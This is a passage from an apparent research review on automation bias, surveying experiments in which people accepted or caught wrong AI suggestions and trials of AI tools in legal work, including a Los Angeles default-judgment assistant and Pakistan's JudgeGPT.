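The "medium" column is the size of each group minus the other two outcomes. Most people who were wrong gave an assessment between the one the evidence supported and the AI's, as anchoring would predict. An office that measured only how often staff accepted bad suggestions unchanged would have missed most of these errors. Judging first gave limited protection. In the second row's group, 49 people were right before they saw the AI's assessment, and only 32 were right afterwards.

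In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries judged nine cases, three of which came with a wrong assessment. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements and asked participants to give their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who judged after seeing it put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong assessments shifted the average judgment by about ten points, but it stayed on the correct side of the scale. In each group, between a fifth and a quarter of participants accepted at least one of the three wrong assessments.

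In the first experiment, correct advice helped people who saw it before judging, but in the second, larger one it made no reliable difference. Wrong advice did harm in both. How far these results apply to a legal form depends on the field being checked, because a reviewer can settle on an estate valuation halfway between two figures but can't do the same with an executor's name or a title number.

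Officials who use the real RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, far less often than people rejected wrong advice in the experiments. Agudo and colleagues contrast this with the fact that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. But the 18% figure covers only high-risk ratings, and officials may mostly be agreeing with low-risk ratings that are correct. To show over-reliance from an agreement rate, researchers would also need to know how often the system was wrong when people agreed with it.

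### Checking figures from company reports

Beck and colleagues set a task closer to that of a paralegal checking a form against a bank statement. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly extracted from it by AI, and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

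Workers caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of figures that appeared in the table under a different year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could find only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

The first of these errors is like a ground rent of £25 instead of £250, and the second is like a title number taken from the plot next door. The third is closer to a genuine clause that doesn't suit the client. The 31% is weak evidence of how a trained conveyancer would do, because the participants were online workers with a few screens of instruction. It also reflects poor understanding as much as deference to the AI. On one table where the AI's figure was right but the rules were hard to apply, only 21% of workers handled it correctly, so most rejected a correct answer. The gap between matching figures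 and applying a rule is still a useful warning, since a reviewer can do the first well and the second badly on the same page.

Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group objected less often, as one would expect if the extra work made people more reluctant to object. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

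Whether the extra step is harmful therefore depends on which mistake is more serious. A conveyancer who wrongly doubts a figure loses a few minutes, while one who passes a wrong figure may leave the buyer with the loss. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally. If five files in a hundred contained an error, a reviewer who approved everything would be 95% accurate but miss every error.

Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptical ones. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking. Contrary to what the researchers expected, neither seeing the AI get its first three figures all right or all wrong nor a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made a difference to later answers. Three figures may be too few to build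 trust, though, while a conveyancer may see hundreds of accurate summaries. Because everyone saw the AI's figures, the study can't show how many errors the same people would have made unaided.

### Adopting a chatbot's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include that comparison. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They say this goes further than using a tool such as a calculator for part of a task, because the person stops evaluating the answer.

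The researchers used seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could ask ChatGPT for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The model was GPT-4o, an older one, but its age matters little because the researchers controlled when it was wrong.

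In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

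The last figure, about four in five, overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of over-reliance. Access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, so an office that measured only average performance could see an improvement even while its staff missed errors they would otherwise have caught.

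People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. If reviewers of legal files behave similarly, a conveyancer's assurance to her supervisor that she is happy with a report may be weak evidence that the AI got it right.

A second study, of 485 people, found the same dependence on the chatbot's accuracy, with or without a 30-second limit per puzzle. In the third, of 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one mattered. A bonus alone had no effect in the emissions study, which hints that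 the feedback was important. A conveyancer rarely gets immediate feedback and may not hear of an error in a report for months, if at all.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 that tested professionals working in their own field rather than volunteers solving puzzles. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

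Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations did harm despite the doctors' training and even though consulting the AI was voluntary. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

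But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given, and do not strictly measure over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises better evidence of over-reliance from a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell below its unaided level when the AI was wrong.

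Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Senior conveyancers may likewise catch more errors than trainees, but a firm that relies on seniority alone should still expect them to miss some they could have found.

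### When errors are rare

In all of these experiments, the machine was often wrong, usually on a third to a half of the items. A useful legal tool would presumably be wrong far less often. Research on visual search, the task of looking for an object in a picture, suggests that each error is harder to catch when errors are rare.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect by asking people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

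Similar results have appeared in professional work. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms showing cancer to their ordinary workload, where cancer was rare, but 12% when half of the cases showed cancer. Researchers disagree about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared in a simple search task once people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in a harder task based on airport baggage, even when people could correct themselves.

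If the 2005 miss rates applied to legal drafts, a more accurate AI would still reduce the number of errors that reach clients, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors that remained. In a batch of 1,000 drafts, reviewers would miss 16 of the 100 faulty drafts if 10% were faulty, and 3 of the 10 if 1% were. An office that had tested its reviewers on an older, less accurate tool would expect them to miss only one or two of those 10.

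There is much less evidence for written material. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) had people sort emails and found that participants detected a smaller share of the malicious ones when these were rare. Sorting emails involves reading, but not comparing a long document with its source. No published experiment appears to have varied how common errors were in legal documents and measured how many the reviewers missed.

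Rarity can also have the opposite effect when the standard is vague. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject borderline ones they had accepted before. A reviewer who rarely sees a bad clause might start objecting to harmless wording. The prevalence effect seems more likely with a wrong sum or a missing covenant, where the draft is either right or wrong and the reviewer has to search it to find out.

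### Studies that found no general bias

Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants assessed teachers' performance after reading a prediction that conflicted with other information about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

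That is good evidence that people don't give machines special authority, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked a narrower question than whether people check what a machine gives them. A solicitor who accepts a wrong summary as readily from a paralegal as from an AI would show no automation bias in their comparison, and the error would still reach the client. For an office, the more relevant comparison is with a solicitor who reads the source herself.

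In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. That experiment took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more careful. In an American experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants agreed with an algorithm more often when it rated black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk.

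Selective adherence could affect routine legal work even without an ethnic stereotype. A paralegal may assume that people who ignore court papers usually owe the money. If the software's figure in a request for default judgment exceeds the amount on the invoice, she may be less likely to ask why, because a valid debt is what she expects. No study cited here tests this.

People also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm, even one that performs better than people do. Beck and colleagues explain that it grows stronger once people have seen the algorithm make a mistake. A conveyancer who has found one embarrassing error in the software's work may start to redo everything by hand. The office then loses the time the software saved but gains protection against its next error.

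In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Distrust may have led doctors to ignore useful advice, but it doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. The doctors wrote their own questions to the model, while the researchers had prepared the instructions for its solo attempt, so the doctors may never have received its best answers.

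Evidence from real clinics is also less alarming than the simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors saw patients who had first used a chatbot. If these doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes might have differed systematically from those of doctors without it. The researchers found no detectable difference, either overall or in diagnosis, tests and treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a particular wrong suggestion, because the researchers compared patterns across the notes and didn't test how doctors handled known errors.

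These findings are compatible with the harm in the other experiments, because people can ignore a good suggestion on one case and accept a bad one on the next. In the first puzzle study, participants rejected about 7% of the chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell them apart. A reviewer needs that ability more than a generally trusting or sceptical attitude.

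### How these tasks compare with reviewing a routine file

The emissions study most resembles routine file review. Its workers saw a short answer next to the source and could approve it more easily than correct it. Conveyancers and probate staff do much the same when they check names, dates and sums. In the cockpit studies, other work also competed for people's attention, as it does in file review.

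Unlike most of the participants, a reviewer in a law office knows the subject, may remember the client's circumstances, and can face professional consequences for signing something false. She can also reopen the file the next day, while participants in several experiments had to finish in one sitting. These differences should lower her miss rate, although the results for doctors suggest that training and responsibility don't remove the problem.

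Other differences probably make her more likely than the participants to accept a wrong suggestion. She may use the same tool for months, and most of its output may be right. The experiments lasted from minutes to a few hours, with frequent errors that could have put people on their guard. None of them tested how carefully someone checks a title summary after seeing two hundred accurate ones.

Most of these experiments also tested only wrong content rather than omissions. Even the emissions workers, who had the source on the screen, were asked only about a figure that the AI had supplied. The flight simulation did include an omission, but the students' gauges showed the event that the machine had failed to report. A conveyancer whose AI-drafted report leaves out a covenant has nothing to show her the omission unless she opens the title register.

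## Trials in which people did legal work with AI

Most trials of AI in legal work have measured the speed and quality of the work, and few have measured whether people notice when the AI is wrong. The study closest to routine file review is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited default judgments that the Los Angeles County Superior Court had already granted, built an AI assistant to check requests for such judgments, and tested it on law students.

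The claimants were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and then collect them. Defendants respond to only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at this court, so in most cases nobody outside the court examines the creditor's papers. The reviewer is much like a probate clerk who compares an application with a will. The reviewer is less like a conveyancer who approves an AI-drafted report, because this assistant checked papers the creditor had filed and drafted nothing for a client, and a person made the decision.

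### What the court passed without AI

The court sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff for manual review. California law sets detailed requirements for debt buyers. Research attorneys, who are lawyers employed by the court, check more than a dozen points in each case. Worledge and colleagues estimated that the attorneys have about four minutes per case, based on the number of requests per week and the attorney hours available, not on timing anyone. The average file has about 55 pages, so an attorney who looked at every page would have a little over four seconds for each.

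The audit covered 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024, all of which ended in default judgments. Trained law students checked each case against guidelines that the researchers had written with the court's judges and research attorneys. Three students independently assessed each case, taking 14 minutes on average, and the researchers treated the majority view on each requirement as the right answer.

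In 4% of the cases, the students found a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim brought too late or missing essential evidence. In 10%, the creditor had asked for more in the request than in the original complaint, and the court should have awarded a smaller sum. In 32%, the creditor should have had to amend its papers first. The study doesn't report how far these groups overlap, so adding the percentages could overstate the share of faulty cases.

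Worledge and colleagues suggest that Los Angeles may produce more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year. The 4% figure alone would mean 1,200 if it held for all 30,000 requests. But that figure is based on only seven or eight of 188 cases, and the audit did not cover debts that the original lender was collecting.

About half of the cases entered the sample as requests, so they test the court's review more fairly than cases chosen because the court had granted them. The study gives the size of this group as 92 in one place and 96 in another. Six of these requests had major defects under the legal requirements in the audit, and the court refused none of them. The court did reject two other cases for administrative errors, but the researchers had dropped those before the review began.

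No AI was involved in those decisions, so over-reliance on it can't explain the misses. They show how poor unaided review can be when nobody opposes the request and the reviewer has four minutes. An AI tool could lead staff into new mistakes and still reduce the total number of bad judgments.

### How the assistant reaches a recommendation

The assistant works through one requirement at a time, such as the rule that a debt buyer must sue within four years of the debtor's last payment. Software first turns the scanned papers into text and stores each page separately. A search by meaning then picks out the pages that seem most relevant, either four or ten depending on the requirement. GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, extracts the passages or tables that bear on the requirement, such as the sentence in the complaint that gives the date of the last payment.

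Next, the program looks for each extracted passage in the original file, allowing for small differences. It replaces the model's version with the wording in the file and discards any passage it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted passages. Later steps can use the results of earlier ones, so the program can compare the date of the last payment with the date of the claim. If any part of a requirement fails, the assistant flags the whole requirement for the reviewer.

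This procedure makes an invented quotation unlikely, but a genuine quotation can still support a wrong recommendation. If the search misses a page that gives a different payment date, the reviewer will see an accurate quotation from the complaint but no sign of the conflict. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely failed on the 20 cases they used to develop the assistant. The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from the right passage.

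The fixed list of requirements helps catch missing content, but only for the items on it. For example, the assistant looks for sworn evidence of the debtor's address in every case, so it can report when there is none.

### The trial with 66 law students

The students attended a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training. A research attorney from the court helped design the training, which used real files and practice reviews. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the same requirements, the same kinds of files and a ten-minute countdown for each case. Only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotations.

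Each student reviewed 12 cases, drawn from the 168 audited files that the researchers had not used to develop the assistant. The student had to decide whether the creditor had satisfied each requirement. When the ten minutes ran out, the website saved the answers and marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Those figures imply about 49 seconds per requirement without AI and 37 seconds with it, or nearly six minutes and a little over four minutes for all seven requirements. The students with the assistant therefore worked at about the pace of the court's own staff.

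The assistant helped most when students had to search through many pages for a particular fact. Errors fell by 62% on the amount of the debt, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the date of the last payment. They fell by only 5% on whether the request matched the complaint.

Students with the assistant rated their confidence 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, access to a chatbot raised confidence by 12 points even though the chatbot was often wrong. One session is too short to show whether the students' confidence would have continued to match their accuracy with longer use.

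### How many defects the students missed

The study also reports recall, the share of defective items that the students rejected. A recall of 91% means that the miss rate, the share they passed as satisfactory, is 9%.

| Requirement | What the student had to establish | Defective items | Recall without AI | Recall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | Sworn evidence supports the date, and the creditor sued within four years of it | 32 | 91% | 97% |
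| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence supports the name and last known address in the complaint | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches complaint | The creditor is not asking for more than it originally claimed | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Charge-off balance | Sworn evidence supports the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence supports the list of companies that have owned the debt since then | 6 | 50% | 50% |
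| Agreement to the debt | A contract or account statement ties the defendant to the debt | 0 | – | – |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the records has signed a statement under penalty of perjury | 0 | – | – |

The number of defective items is a count of reviews, and several students sometimes reviewed the same file. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. The total of 408 is about half of the 792 that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, perhaps because the researchers used only reviews that they could pair with a review of the same case in the other group.

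Recall did not improve with AI on the debtor's address or the chain of title. The percentages imply that students missed six of the 19 defective addresses without AI and seven with it, a difference too small to show harm. On the chain of title, both groups missed three of the six defects. Judging this requirement means following the debt from one owner to the next, so a quotation from a single page may not be enough. But six defects are too few to show whether the assistant makes a difference on this sort of task.

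Across all the requirements, the recall figures imply that students missed 22 of 89 defects (about 25%) without AI and 14 (about 16%) with it. Most of the improvement came from comparing the request with the complaint, where misses fell from seven to one. On the other requirements combined, misses fell only from 15 to 13 out of 71.

Worledge and colleagues caution that some of the changes in recall come from one or two cases. They apply this warning to the comparison of the request with the complaint, although the percentages work out to six fewer misses. Some of those six may have been repeated reviews of the same file.

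The assistant improved accuracy mainly by stopping students from rejecting papers that were in order. Based on the published rates, students made about 167 wrong decisions without AI and 91 with it, out of 1,428 in each group. Wrong rejections accounted for about 68 of the 76 fewer errors, and missed defects accounted for the other eight.

The reverse happened when students compared the request with the complaint. With AI, they found many more of the defects but also wrongly rejected more sound requests (about 18, compared with 13 without it). Accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%. A court that looked only at accuracy would not see that the assistant reduced missed defects most on this requirement.

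Major defects remained hard to catch. In 11 reviews of cases with a major defect, students wrongly passed the case five times, three without AI and two with it. The court had passed all six major defects in its sample of requests, but the students had more time and an explicit list of requirements, so the comparison does not measure the value of AI on its own.

The recall figures are also harder to interpret because a defective item counted as missed if a student ran out of time before reaching it. Students without the assistant worked more slowly and were probably more likely to run out of time. Some of the reduction in misses may therefore have come from students finishing more of the file rather than judging it better.

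### How often students followed the assistant's mistakes

On average, the assistant alone was right on about 93% of the requirements, students without it on 88%, and students with it on 94%. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. The researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, comparing the request with the complaint, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone, so they must have overruled some correct recommendations.

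Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance using only the items on which the assistant's recommendation was wrong. They compared how often students with and without the assistant answered those items correctly. A lower rate among students with the assistant suggests that the wrong recommendations misled people who could otherwise have answered correctly.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they generally did worse on the items it got wrong than students who did not see its recommendation. The researchers describe the difference as small, a few cases per requirement, and show it in a chart without a total or a statistical test. Following correct recommendations helped the students more than following wrong ones hurt them.

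The chart also combines the assistant's wrongful approvals of defective items with its false alarms about sound ones. A student who accepts a false alarm delays the creditor, but one who accepts a wrongful approval may leave the defendant with a judgment for money he doesn't owe. For unopposed work, a court would need to know how often students accepted wrongful approvals.

Historical bias is a separate risk, since a model could treat defendants differently according to their names. To test for this, the researchers replaced the names in 155 cases with names that readers tend to associate with a particular race or gender. The assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test involved only the assistant, so it doesn't rule out selective adherence among the people who use it.

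### How far the Los Angeles results go

Unlike most of the experiments on wrong suggestions, this study used real files with real defects. About 6% of the items were defective, so the students had to find fairly rare errors, as court staff do. The assistant also made its own mistakes, and far fewer than the AI made in most of those experiments. This realism left the study with few defects to learn from.

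A draft of the same study shows how much the recall figures depend on a few cases. In the draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), recall on the charge-off balance fell from 82% to 76% with AI, but in the later version it rose from 79% to 86%. The later analysis used 204 reviews per group instead of 217, and the number of defective balances dropped from 17 to 14. The draft's audit covered 100 judgments and found that 4% needed a smaller sum, compared with 10% in the later, larger audit. Both audits found major defects in 4% of judgments.

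The answers the researchers used to mark the students are also uncertain. The students who did the audit agreed about the charge-off balance in 92% of cases, but only about 7% of the balances reviewed in the trial were defective, so disagreements were about as common as defects. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.50 for the charge-off balance to 0.77 for the debtor's address on the requirements where defects occurred. Taking the majority of three views should have removed some of the mistakes, but a few of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions.

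The participants were law students new to debt collection cases, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. An experienced attorney might reject bad recommendations more easily or benefit less from good ones. Law students are still a reasonable group to test because they often become court clerks, and the court is considering giving this work to clerks.

Both groups also had advantages that the court's staff lack. Unlike the court's standard procedure, the website listed every requirement and asked for a decision on each. Such a checklist can improve accuracy even without AI. Students also had up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four for staff. With less time, students without the assistant might have missed more defects, making the assistant look more useful. But if everyone had used all of that shorter time, the assistant could not have saved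 any.

The session was too short to test complacency, because after a dozen cases a student has little reason to assume that the assistant will be right next time. After a year of using it, a research attorney might stop opening the quotations, or might have learned which recommendations to distrust. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and plan a year-long study at the court.

In August, Stanford University (2026) announced more funding for its work with the court, this time to give people without lawyers a fairer chance to defend themselves. It is unclear whether the year-long study has begun. Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026) reported in March that judges at the same court are getting a different tool, from the company Learned Hand, in a pilot. Results from that pilot would not be evidence about the default judgment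 assistant.

Stanford Law School has said the default judgment assistant is meant to identify more invalid requests in much less time. The trial supports the claim about time, but its evidence on invalid requests is weaker because it comes mainly from one requirement that involves comparing two documents.

### Other trials with law students

In a 2024 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 59 law students worked on drafting assignments with or without GPT-4. According to a summary by Worledge and colleagues, the students were much faster with AI, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. These results don't show whether the students checked what the model wrote, because careful editing of poor drafts and light editing of adequate ones could produce the same average quality.

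The form of the AI's output can matter more than whether a person has AI. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to find relevant text in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. Some students received a one-sentence AI summary, some received AI highlights in the complaint, some received both, and the rest had no AI.

Highlighting alone reduced the time by about 30%, with no loss on the researchers' measures of quality. A summary alone made no difference to speed or quality. The two together saved time, but less than highlighting alone. Highlighting may have directed students to the document they had to read anyway, while the summary gave them another text to read. The summary was only one sentence, far shorter than an AI-drafted report on title, so longer summaries might still be useful.

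Highlighting could also draw attention away from whatever the AI failed to mark. If it marked the ground rent in a lease but not the clause that doubles it, a conveyancer might skim over that clause. Nielsen and colleagues compared students with and without the aids, but did not compare accurate and faulty highlighting. They also mention earlier work outside law suggesting that highlighting could reduce quality. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and the team tested a model already in commercial use.

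Later tools improved the quality of the work as well as its speed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to work on six legal tasks with no AI or with one of two AI tools from 2024. One was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

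Each tool significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The benefits were especially large for complex tasks such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. o1-preview deepened the students' legal analysis. Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (false statements or sources that an AI makes up).

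These results are encouraging for drafting, but a student can produce better work on average and still miss an occasional invented source. The hallucination result is the most relevant to review because it concerns false material left in the students' finished work. It depends on both how often the tool made something up and how often the student removed it. Measuring automation bias requires separating these two rates, though a firm choosing software may not need to.

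Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz in which about 100 upper-level law students synthesised legal materials, one group with AI and the other without. The group with AI finished sooner and did 50% to 70% better. All the students then applied the material to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers suggest that the AI had given them a stronger foundation for their own analysis.

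In the final stage, every student used AI to revise a memo. Students with weaker drafts often improved them, but some with stronger drafts made theirs worse. In its account, the law school doesn't say how many did, and it attributes the decline to students letting AI replace careful thought.

A good draft can get worse in this way if its author accepts an AI revision that removes a necessary qualification. That would be over-reliance in the strict sense, because she had it right before. But some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be followed by scores closer to the average. A student whose first draft received a lucky high mark would probably score lower on the second even without AI. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no unaided group from which to estimate the size of this effect.

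### Studies of practising lawyers

A limited search found no trial in which researchers gave practising lawyers, conveyancers, judges or court staff deliberately wrong AI output and counted how many of the errors they caught. Such experiments exist in other professions, including the trial with physicians. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts deliberately inaccurate scores for students' work. When the score was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated than if it was labelled as human. A similar trial in conveyancing would compare reports on the same property titles from people who had a faulty AI draft and people who worked from the register alone.

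The studies of legal professionals mostly measured something other than automation bias. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees checked AI-generated summaries of complaints as part of their specialised work. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, checking took 83 seconds per complaint instead of 148. Highlighting the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time.

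The two employees did almost exactly what a reviewer of AI-assisted paperwork does. They said that highlighting the influential words increased their trust in the summaries. They may have checked faster because they found the evidence more easily, or because they looked for less of it. The time saved doesn't show which, because the study had only two participants and no planted errors.

Worledge and colleagues mention another small study, by Tan and others, in which four lawyers who specialise in software and intellectual property used a language model to check dataset licences. They saved substantial time, but Tan and others did not measure whether the lawyers' accuracy changed.

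Lawyers may also distrust a document because they believe AI wrote it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia to assess two one-page acknowledgements of debt, in which a tenant admits owing rent. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-written. The researchers swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

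Participants rated the documents' correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.69 when the label named a human author and 4.21 when it named AI. In direct comparison, 35 of the 75 participants thought the document with the human label was more correct, seven thought the one with the AI label was, and 33 rated them equally. The lawyers seemed less affected by the label than the students, but that difference could be due to chance.

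The lower ratings are the reverse of what people usually fear from automation bias, and they involved a document that a law office might produce every week. But both documents met the legal requirements, so the participants had no serious error to catch. The ratings show suspicion of the label, but a suspicious lawyer might still miss a wrong date. The researchers collected the ratings in early 2024, when lawyers had less experience of AI drafting, and a conveyancer who now uses it every day may no longer react to the label.

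### Judges and AI recommendations

The largest experiment with legal professionals, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. Most of them got access to JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to search Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites its sources in footnotes. Of the judges with access, 1,197 also received training in using the tool, including how to check its answers, and 180 took a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 judges took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

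Judges who had the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with only the general course. Districts with more specifically trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases per district a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality did not decline on the researchers' measures.

That suggests that AI did not cause an obvious loss of quality across the courts, but it can't show whether a judge overlooked a particular false statement. Judges submitted the judgments for the writing analysis through the training courses. A language model then compared the quality of judgments written before and after the training. Its choices matched the pooled assessment of two lawyers in 70.6% of comparisons, while the lawyers agreed with each other in 73.0%. None of these measures tested the judgments for planted errors.

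The appeal rate would be an even weaker measure for default judgments, because a defendant who never answered the claim may not know there is anything to appeal. In Pakistan's contested cases, by contrast, the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes in the judgment.

The judges' conversations with JudgeGPT also show that the specific training led judges to use it more for improving or summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions. A judge can compare an edited paragraph with her own draft, but she may have to research a legal question again to verify an answer. Limiting AI to improving and summarising text could prevent some errors, even if judges check no more carefully than before.

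Research on bail and sentencing goes back further. American courts have for years given judges risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed this research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often overruled the scores, and the review found no sign of over-reliance so far.

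Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern AI. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, access to the score made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions in either direction. A single judge made the bail decisions and rejected 30% of the recommendations (Harvard University, 2024), so the result may reflect one person's habits. As with the RisCanvi scores in Catalonia, the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether the judge relied too heavily on the score.

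Stevenson and Doleac, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that risk scores had less influence on sentencing in Virginia over time, which suggests that people do not inevitably grow complacent. Nielsen and colleagues mention a similar decline in a separate 2018 study by Stevenson, and they think the judges in that study probably returned to their earlier way of working. When the Virginia judges departed from the scores, they tended to be more lenient towards young defendants and harsher towards black defendants, so their decisions were not always fairer.

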